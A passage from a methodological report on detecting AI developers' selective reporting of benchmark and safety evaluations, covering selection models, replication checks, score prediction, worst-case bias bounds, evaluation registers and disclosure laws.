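The analyst then fits the weights twice, with and without the monotone constraint, to check whether any rise with the p-value. Rufibach's selectMeta package fits both versions, but it uses two-sided p-values and treats all results as independent. To change it to one-sided p-values, the analyst keeps only the first two terms of the earlier formula for Hᵢⱼ and redefines z(p) as the z-score that gives a one-sided p-value of p.

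A newer package, metaselection, uses one-sided p-values and allows for related results. *Meta-Analytic Selection Models for Dependent Effect Sizes* (Pustejovsky, Joshi and Citkowicz, 2026) explains that the package warns users if most estimates point in the opposite direction from the one they specified. This warning would alert an analyst who had oriented a whole set of safety tests the wrong way. The analyst has to choose where the steps fall, and the package has no option to make the weights monotone. By default it also applies a prior that peaks at a weight of 0.5, which could influence the answer when data are scarce, so the analyst should repeat the fit without it.

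Rufibach's test for constant weights also needs a change. It simulates results one at a time, but it should simulate them in groups that resemble real releases, with correlated scores. Otherwise it will underestimate how far the weights can fall by chance. Public reports give little basis for choosing the correlation, so the analyst would have to try several values.

Finally, the analyst would vary the other assumptions, such as the choice of predecessor and the shape of the distribution of true gains, and leave out one developer at a time in case a single company drives the result. The location of the steps in the weight function also matters, since nobody knows what thresholds developers use, if any. Citkowicz, Pustejovsky and Joshi (2026), in *Estimating beta-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects*, avoid choosing thresholds by using a smooth curve for the weights.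 Their simulations gave almost unbiased estimates of the average effect with this method. They recommend it for larger datasets, but found that step functions can be more precise when selection is mild.

The analyst can also check different methods against one another. Chen and Pustejovsky (2026) demonstrate a step-function model alongside a regression-based correction and a sensitivity analysis in *Addressing selective reporting bias in meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes*. The bounds in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* provide another check. They depend on the unknown share of results that developers published, so the analyst would calculate them for a range of shares, such as 10% to 90%.

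### What the existing datasets contain

Benchmarking-Cultures-25, the dataset that Baack and colleagues built from 2025 release announcements, would help an analyst choose comparisons but not calculate p-values. It has only four fields for each mention of a benchmark, and at least two of them presumably identify the model and the benchmark. The remaining fields are too few to hold a score, a standard error and a sample size, so the analyst would have to collect at least some of these from the announcements.

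There are also few results per developer. The 112 releases that highlighted any benchmark average about ten for each of the 11 developers. AIME 2025 appeared in at most 65 releases, or about six per developer. Baack and colleagues also merged some variants of a benchmark under one name, and the analyst would need to separate them again. For example, they combined "HumanEval Pass@1", which specifies one attempt per problem, with "HumanEval", which does not specify the number of attempts.

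The Every Eval Ever database is far larger, with more than 200,000 results from leaderboards, papers and test logs in May 2026, or about nine per model. It has fields for standard errors, confidence intervals and sample sizes, but contributors can leave them empty. When Batzner and colleagues weighted its 31 source formats equally, only 30% of records included a sample size. Some records include a model's answers to individual questions, which would let an analyst calculate paired standard errors exactly.

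Most of these results provide little evidence about developers' choices, because outsiders ran the tests. *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on the same database, covers 101,955 results. The developer was the only source of results for 15.1% of model–benchmark pairs on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A model fitted to all the results would mainly estimate how leaderboard operators and volunteers choose what to test and upload.

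The database labels results by who ran the evaluation, so an analyst could keep only the developers' own results, but these are the most poorly documented. For the 180 model–benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic setup information on average, and the developers' contained none. The analyst would also have to remove duplicates, because the database keeps repeated runs as separate records.

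### Many results but few decisions

If a developer publishes 20 scores for a new model, they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. An unusually good model will tend to score well on most of the benchmarks. For estimating an average, m results with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Suppose 11 developers publish 20 results each, and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. The 220 results are then worth about 21 independent ones.

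Developers also make publication decisions for groups of results. Suppose developers make 100 releases and run ten evaluations on each, and each of the 1,000 results independently has a 50% chance of being significant. A developer publishes all ten results for a release if at least seven are significant, and otherwise publishes none. On average, developers will publish results for about 17 releases, with 127 significant results and 45 nonsignificant ones.

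An analyst who knew that half of all results were significant would give nonsignificant results a relative weight of 0.35, which would imply at least 82 missing results. The true number is 828. The lower bound is correct but far too low, because even significant results usually go unpublished when the rest of the release does badly.

Standard selection models ignore both kinds of dependence. In their tutorial on the *metaselection* package, Pustejovsky, Joshi and Citkowicz (2025) warn that ignoring correlations between results can lead to too many false positives and confidence intervals that are too narrow.

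*Estimation and inference for step-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects* (Pustejovsky, Citkowicz and Joshi, 2025) handles the correlations in two stages. The first stage estimates the average effect, the heterogeneity and the weights as if all results were independent. The second calculates the uncertainty by treating each study, with all its results, as a single unit. The paper's preferred method is the clustered bootstrap, which draws whole studies at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset, and then refits the model. This is repeated hundreds or thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the confidence interval.

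*Investigating selective reporting in meta-analyses of dependent effect sizes* (Pustejovsky, 2025) describes a test of this on simulated sets of 15 to 120 studies, each with correlated results. In the simulations, nonsignificant results were between 2% and 100% as likely to appear as significant ones. The corrected estimates of the average effect had little bias, and the bootstrap intervals had acceptable coverage in sets of 15, 30 and 60 studies. But the corrected estimates were less precise than the ordinary average, so the ordinary average may be the better choice when selection is mild.

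These findings concern the average effect, but the weights can be much harder to estimate. *Selection models for meta-analyses of dependent effect sizes* (Joshi, Rodgers and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 81 results from 41 studies on whether the colour red makes people seem more attractive. The estimated weight for nonsignificant results was 0.55, with a bootstrap interval of 0.05 to 2.88. Nonsignificant results could therefore be anywhere from a twentieth to almost three times as likely as significant ones to appear.

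With about a dozen developers, the method is unlikely to give a useful estimate of the weights. A dozen is fewer than the smallest simulated set, and less than a third of the number of studies in the colour example. If the bootstrap draws from 11 developers, each one will be absent from about 35% of the samples, so the estimates could vary widely depending on which companies are included. Treating each release as a separate unit would give about 100 units, but the intervals would probably be too narrow because one company's releases share staff and a publication policy.

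Small datasets cause problems even when results are independent. *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* included only meta-analyses with at least 30 estimates, because smaller ones provide too little data to distinguish selection from heterogeneity. *Correcting for publication bias in a meta-analysis with the p-uniform\* method* tested two selection models on simulated sets of ten studies. In one condition with no average effect, high heterogeneity and extreme selection, one model's 95% intervals for heterogeneity contained the true value only 77% of the time. The other model, a one-step model, produced intervals that had acceptable coverage when heterogeneity was high but were too wide when it was lower.

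The two-stage method also does not handle joint publication decisions. In the simulations, each result's chance of publication depended only on its own p-value. Pustejovsky says new models are needed for cases where several results are selected together.

*Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026) takes a different approach to studies that report only some of their outcomes, repeatedly filling in the missing ones with plausible values. Its simulations include sets of only 6 and 12 studies, which is closer to the scale of the AI industry. But an analyst would need to know which evaluations a developer ran but did not report, and developers' reports rarely include this information.

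Results that were certain to be reported could help more. Eleven of the colour studies were preregistered. When Pustejovsky assumed that such studies are always reported and gave them a weight of 1, the estimated weight for the other studies' nonsignificant results fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Its standard error fell from 0.62 to 0.37, which still left the estimate imprecise. This approach assumes that the two groups of studies have the same average true effect, since otherwise a real difference between them could look like selection. AI developers provide little material for such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a preregistration link, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

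### The best and worst cases

The selection model is most likely to work when a developer tests many variants on the same benchmark. Suppose a developer publishes scores for 60 variants of an AI model over a year, all on one benchmark with 1,000 questions and compared with the same baseline model. The standard errors are then nearly equal, so the monotone assumption would hold even if the developer chose which results to publish based on their scores.

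Even in this case, if the baseline model scored one standard error too low by chance (about 1.3 points for a score of 80%), every variant's gain would look about 1.3 points too large. Equal standard errors also rule out Andrews and Kasy's comparison between precise and imprecise results, so the estimate depends on the assumed distribution of true gains. The estimate would apply only to that developer and benchmark.

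The other extreme is a single system card with a mixture of safety results, such as the expert ratings, virology scores and attack success rates that Anthropic has published.

| | 60 variants on one benchmark | Safety results in one system card |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | No better than the baseline | Different for each test, or missing |
| Standard errors | Calculable from scores and number of questions | Often missing |
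| Result the developer wants | Higher score | Sometimes unclear |
| Publication decisions | Possibly one per variant | Possibly one for the whole card |

A clustered bootstrap that resamples whole cards can't measure uncertainty when there is only one card. It would draw the same card every time and give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly suggest that the estimate is certain.

### What a careful analyst could publish

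American Institutes for Research's *How to Read Step-Function Selection Model Results* (2025) suggests describing a weight as how many times as often studies above a p-value threshold are selected. Suppose the analysis of mathematics benchmarks found clear evidence of selection, and the result survived every change of assumptions. With invented numbers, the strongest sentence the analyst could publish would be something like this:

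> In our sample of developers' mathematics comparisons, we estimate that results with one-sided p-values above 0.025 were 0.4 times as likely to be reported as results with smaller p-values (95% interval 0.2 to 0.8). We assume that true gains follow a normal distribution and that developers decide separately whether to report each result.

The weights are only relative, so the analyst could not say that developers withheld 60% of their weaker results. If developers decide on whole releases at once, the second assumption is false, and the analyst would have to say that the weight describes the published record instead of a developer's policy.

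If the analysis found no clear selection, the strongest sentence would be closer to this:

> We found no clear evidence that results with smaller p-values were more likely to appear. However, our 95% interval for the weight of other results relative to significant gains (0.3 to 1.5) is also consistent with significant gains being three times as likely to appear.

The interval in the second sentence should come from the fit without the monotone constraint, which allows weights above 1. The analyst could not also claim that the developers had published everything, since they might have withheld strong and weak results at the same rate. Neither sentence would be justified for the single system card. There, the analyst could only list the published results and ask the developer what else it had tested.

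## What other evidence can reveal withheld evaluations?

An outsider who can run a model can gather evidence beyond its published p-values. They can repeat a published test to see whether the developer reported an unusually lucky run, or run a test that the developer left out and compare the score with the published ones. To learn which tests the developer ran in private, however, they need a record of those tests, which the developer would have to register or disclose.

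### Repeating published tests

The research group Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It compared its own scores with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 0.60 |
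| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it could easily have missed small ones. Epoch's standard errors are 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be significant. These standard errors also appear to include chance variation from which questions are in the benchmark. If both scores come from the same 198 questions, that variation is the same for both, so a test that left it out would have been more sensitive.

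Seven of the eight published scores came from the models' developers (Mistral's came from a third party). Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. By chance alone, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a small bias, and developers' scores may also be higher because they know better how to run their own models.

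Larger gaps do occur. Anthropic reported 65% on the same benchmark for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Differences in prompts or other settings could explain some or all of the gap.

GPQA Diamond is now less useful for this purpose because the best models have nearly perfect scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, so a reported score could exaggerate its performance by at most 3.7 points.

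A comparison like Epoch's can reveal when a developer ran a test many times and published the best run, but not when it published accurate scores on its five best benchmarks and withheld the other twenty. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure.

### What the repeats can say about selection

Repeated tests can also reveal selection. Andrews and Kasy used replications this way to check their selection model. Without selection, a significant original result with a nonsignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. In experimental economics and psychology, the imbalance implied that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than nonsignificant ones.

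More generally, let f(a, b) be the density of published cases in which the original result is a and the repeat is b. Then

f(b, a) / f(a, b) = w(b) / w(a)

where w is the chance of publication as a function of the original result. The method therefore gives the whole weight function up to scale.

The equation can also be checked for consistency. If the estimates show that a result of 3 is twice as likely to be published as a result of 2, and a result of 2 is three times as likely as a result of 1, the estimates should also show that 3 is six times as likely as 1. If they don't, publication depended on something other than the original result.

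The method requires each repeat to use a new sample from the same population, which for a benchmark means new questions. Rerunning a model on the old questions can change its answers, but any luck from the choice of questions remains.

This shared luck can be most of the total. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model either solved a problem all five times or failed it all five times for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, 74% of the variance in a single run's score came from the choice of problems. If a developer published a score that was 4 points too high by luck, a rerun on the same problems would therefore be about 3 points too high on average. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. (The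 models ran at a setting that makes their answers fairly consistent, so reruns could remove more of the luck at other settings.)

Andrews and Kasy's ratio still works when the repeat uses the old questions, because the shared luck raises both scores equally. But fewer pairs will have only one significant result, so the estimate will need more data. The average drop from the original scores to the repeats will also understate how much selection inflated the originals.

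Reruns are more informative about the gap between two models than about one model's score, because comparing models on the same questions cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. Wang found that on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from variation in the models' answers. In that case, at most about a fifth of a lead due to luck would remain after both models were rerun.

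Annual contests provide new questions. A tester could check a model's published score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest by running the model on the 2026 one. The new contest may be easier or harder, so the tester would also have to run some older models on both contests for comparison.

### Running the tests that a developer left out

If a developer has released a model, outsiders can run the benchmarks missing from its announcement. A low score on its own proves little, because the benchmark may be hard. The tester needs to know what score to expect from a model with those published results. The test could go as follows:

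1. List the suitable benchmarks that existed when the developer released the model.
2. Use the scores of earlier models to learn how results on different benchmarks go together.
3. Predict the new model's score on each omitted benchmark from its published scores. Also predict each published score from the others.
4. Run the omitted benchmarks and compare the real scores with the predictions.

If the developer omitted benchmarks for reasons unrelated to its scores, the predictions should be about right on average. If it omitted them because the model did badly, the real scores should be lower than predicted.

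Several groups now predict missing scores, mostly to avoid the cost of running tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern in the scores. One measures general capability, and the other separates types of task, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other.

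The BenchPress method converts percentage scores to log-odds, then predicts each score from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction based on the two numbers. In a test that hid half of a model's known scores, its median prediction error was 4.6 points.

In another test, BenchPress predicted the scores of 27 models from five or ten of each model's own scores and data on models released earlier. The median error was 4.83 points with five scores and 2.57 points with ten. These figures understate the error on the scores BenchPress had to predict, because they count the supplied scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 30 known scores and ten are supplied, the median of all 30 errors is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. If those 20 errors are roughly normal, a median of 2.57 points implies that their standard deviation is about 8 points.

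With errors that large, a score on one omitted benchmark would have to be about 16 points below the prediction to stand out. If the errors were independent, an average over 20 omitted benchmarks would have to be only about 3.5 points below. But the errors are probably correlated, because a developer's published scores may make the model look better than it is at everything. A tester would therefore do better to combine results from many releases.

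Three problems make the test harder to interpret.

The scores used to make the predictions may themselves be selectively reported. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two inconsistent figures for the share that came from the models' own developers, about half and about four fifths. If developers tend to publish their good scores, the benchmark averages will be too high, and so will the predictions. An honest developer's omitted scores would then look suspiciously low. The tester could avoid this by using only scores from independent runs.

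BenchPress has also been checked only against published scores, so nobody knows whether it is equally accurate for unpublished ones. This uncertainty is greater for general-purpose language models used as predictors. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points when given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points without them. Part of this difference may come from memorized published results, which would not help predict unpublished ones. Safety tests may also be harder to predict, since a benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five most weakly related to general capability.

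Finally, a shortfall does not show that the developer saw the low score. Developers may train their models to do well on the benchmarks they plan to publish, and never run the others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test of this kind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their model gives each AI system a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. They estimated the systems' capabilities once from 9 benchmarks that major developers had reported, and again from 10 that those developers had not.

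Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of improvement at the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference was not significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark set the scale. This is some evidence against a large effect, but little evidence about any one company, because a benchmark counted as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. A company could therefore omit its own bad result on a benchmark that counted as reported. Google DeepMind, one of the eight, funded the study.

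Running the omitted tests is expensive, so an alternative is to try to infer selection from the gaps in existing tables of scores. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried this with academic results, using the Heckman model from economics. The model has one equation for the score and another for whether anyone reports it, and estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two. A positive correlation means that researchers tend to report results that are better than expected.

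In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate reached 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The other estimates included 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. The negative estimate would mean that translation researchers prefer to report bad results. The paper concludes that the method needs a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself, such as a journal's page limit.

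Researchers can simulate how selective reporting affects rankings even when they don't know how much of it occurs. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) took known scores for 30 models and hid about three quarters of the scores. Models moved an average of 3.7 places in the ranking when the scores were hidden at random, and 5.0 to 6.6 places when high or low scores were much more likely to remain. The simulation does not identify which scores are missing from real tables.

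Better predictions would make the direct test more sensitive. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reduced the typical error on the BenchPress data by 23% relative to an older method, but the older method was little better than predicting each benchmark's average. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses models' answers to individual questions, which contain more information than overall scores.

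### How large could the bias be?

An analyst who can't run any tests can still calculate how misleading the published average could be if developers had withheld a given share of their results. Zhou, Huang and Hattori (2023), in *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias*, state Copas and Jackson's formula for the largest possible bias:

largest bias = (Σᵢ 1/ηᵢ) / (Σᵢ 1/ηᵢ²) × φ(Φ⁻¹(P)) / P

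P is the share of all results that were published, and φ is the normal density. As in the monotone model, ηᵢ² is a study's squared standard error plus the heterogeneity, τ². The formula assumes that the latent results are normally distributed and that less precise studies are never more likely to be published than more precise ones. Because it does not assume that selection depends on the p-value or favours good results, it is suitable for AI evaluations, where developers may select by score or withhold alarming successes.

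Copas and Jackson applied it to 14 trials of steroid treatment to prevent deaths among premature babies. In the published trials, treatment appeared to reduce the odds of death by 38%. If only 60% of all trials had been published, leaving about nine unpublished, the worst-case confidence interval would include no benefit.

Suppose the developer that published eight gains averaging 5 points measured each gain with a standard error of 1.7 points, and the true gains have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Then η is 4, and the first part of the formula is also 4.

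| Share of results published | Largest bias | Lowest possible average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 60% | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 40% | 3.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 5.6 points | −0.6 points |

If the developer ran 20 evaluations, its eight published results are 40% of the total, and the average gain must be at least 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 in the original example. The average gain could be zero or negative only if the developer published about a quarter of its results or fewer. These limits don't account for chance error in the published average, which is considerable with eight results.

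The calculation requires knowing η, and selection makes η look too small. If the developer published only its eight best results, their standard deviation would be about 2.2 points instead of 4. An analyst who used 2.2 would conclude that the average gain was at least 2.8 points, twice the true figure. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* recommends repeating the calculation with several plausible values of τ.

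The same paper shows that the assumption about precision can fail when publication depends on p-values. Suppose a new model is worse than the old one at some task. A precise test will almost certainly show the loss, and the developer will withhold the result, but an imprecise test will sometimes show a gain by luck, which the developer will publish. Less precise results are therefore more likely to appear for tasks at which the model got worse.

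The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, which allows greater precision to make publication more likely above some level of true effect and less likely below it, or the reverse. This covers every rule in which the chance of publication only rises, or only falls, with the z-score or its absolute value. The new limits have no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the selection rule that causes the most bias.

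In most of the paper's simulations, the new range was one to three times as wide as the original. The extra width was needed because the real bias often exceeded the original limit when selection depended on z-scores. In the example above, all eight results are equally precise, so the original formula is enough. For a mixture of large and small benchmarks, the wider range is safer.

### What a register would add

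To use Copas and Jackson's formula, an analyst needs to know what share of results developers published, and so far can only guess it. A register of evaluations would supply that share. Developers would record each test before running it, as drug companies do with clinical trials, and readers could count the tests whose results were never published.

The selection model can use this information directly. In Andrews and Kasy's version for this situation, each published result contributes its usual term to the likelihood, but without the division by Aᵢ, and each unpublished one contributes the probability that it would go unpublished:

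L = ∏ f(yᵢ)w(pᵢ) × ∏ (1 − Aⱼ)

The first product covers the published results and the second covers the unpublished ones. The weights are now actual probabilities, so halving all of them no longer cancels out. It makes the published results less probable and the missing ones more probable. To calculate Aⱼ, the analyst needs the approximate standard error of each missing result, so the register should include the planned number of questions.

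An analyst who knows the denominator still doesn't know what the missing results showed. In the earlier example, researchers obtained 200 results and published 50 significant and 25 nonsignificant ones. The other 125 could all be significant or all nonsignificant, so from the register alone the analyst can conclude only that between 50 and 175 of the 200 were significant. Narrowing that range still requires either the model's assumptions about true effects or the missing results.

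AI research has little tradition of registration. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues do not require it. Researchers in other fields who have tried it generally recommend it, but say it can add stress and make projects longer. These drawbacks matter more to a company trying to release a model quickly.

Secrecy is another obstacle, since a public list of planned tests could reveal an unreleased product or a worrying line of research. A developer could instead give the list to a trusted outsider. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard similarly gives full credit to developers that tell either the public or a credible third party in advance how they will interpret results.

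The hardest problem is deciding what to register. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that developers run the same benchmarks many times during training to track progress and choose between versions, and announce only a small fraction of the scores. Registering every run would produce a huge list of results, most of them irrelevant to the released model. A more practical rule would cover only versions the developer is considering for release, but the developer could then test a version informally and register it only if it did well.

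Red-team exercises are unplanned because testers follow up whatever they find. A developer could still register the start of each exercise, the number of testers and the time available. Readers would then know that an exercise took place, even if they never saw its results.

Registering a benchmark's design is not enough to reveal withheld evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* asks whether the people who built an evaluation published a timestamped plan beforehand, including their rules for choosing tasks. Such a plan makes it harder to adjust the benchmark to get a desired result, but a developer could still run the finished benchmark on 30 versions of its model and publish only one score.

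### What the law requires

Several laws now make developers document or disclose safety tests, but none clearly requires a complete list of the evaluations they run.

| Source of the duty | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation methods and results for general-purpose models | Regulators, on request |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluations of systemic risk | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
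| California's SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Mainly published safety plans and summaries | The public and a state office |
| US Federal Trade Commission demands | Whatever documents the Commission requests | Commission staff |

The EU AI Act comes closest to full disclosure. It requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results. For the most capable models, the documentation must describe the evaluation strategies in detail and cover adversarial testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and evaluate models itself. But the Act does not explicitly require the documentation to include every test, and it exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market.

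Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The Code does not require reports on ordinary capability benchmarks.

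California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When a large developer releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

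New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. The governor signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model, so they may not apply to a model that the developer tests and then cancels, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. They also let developers choose which capability scores to advertise.

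Government investigators can demand documents that a company never intended to publish. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such a demand could uncover withheld evaluations if it covers them. The public would normally learn about them only if the Commission brought a case or published its findings. Two companies under investigation also would not be a representative sample of the industry.
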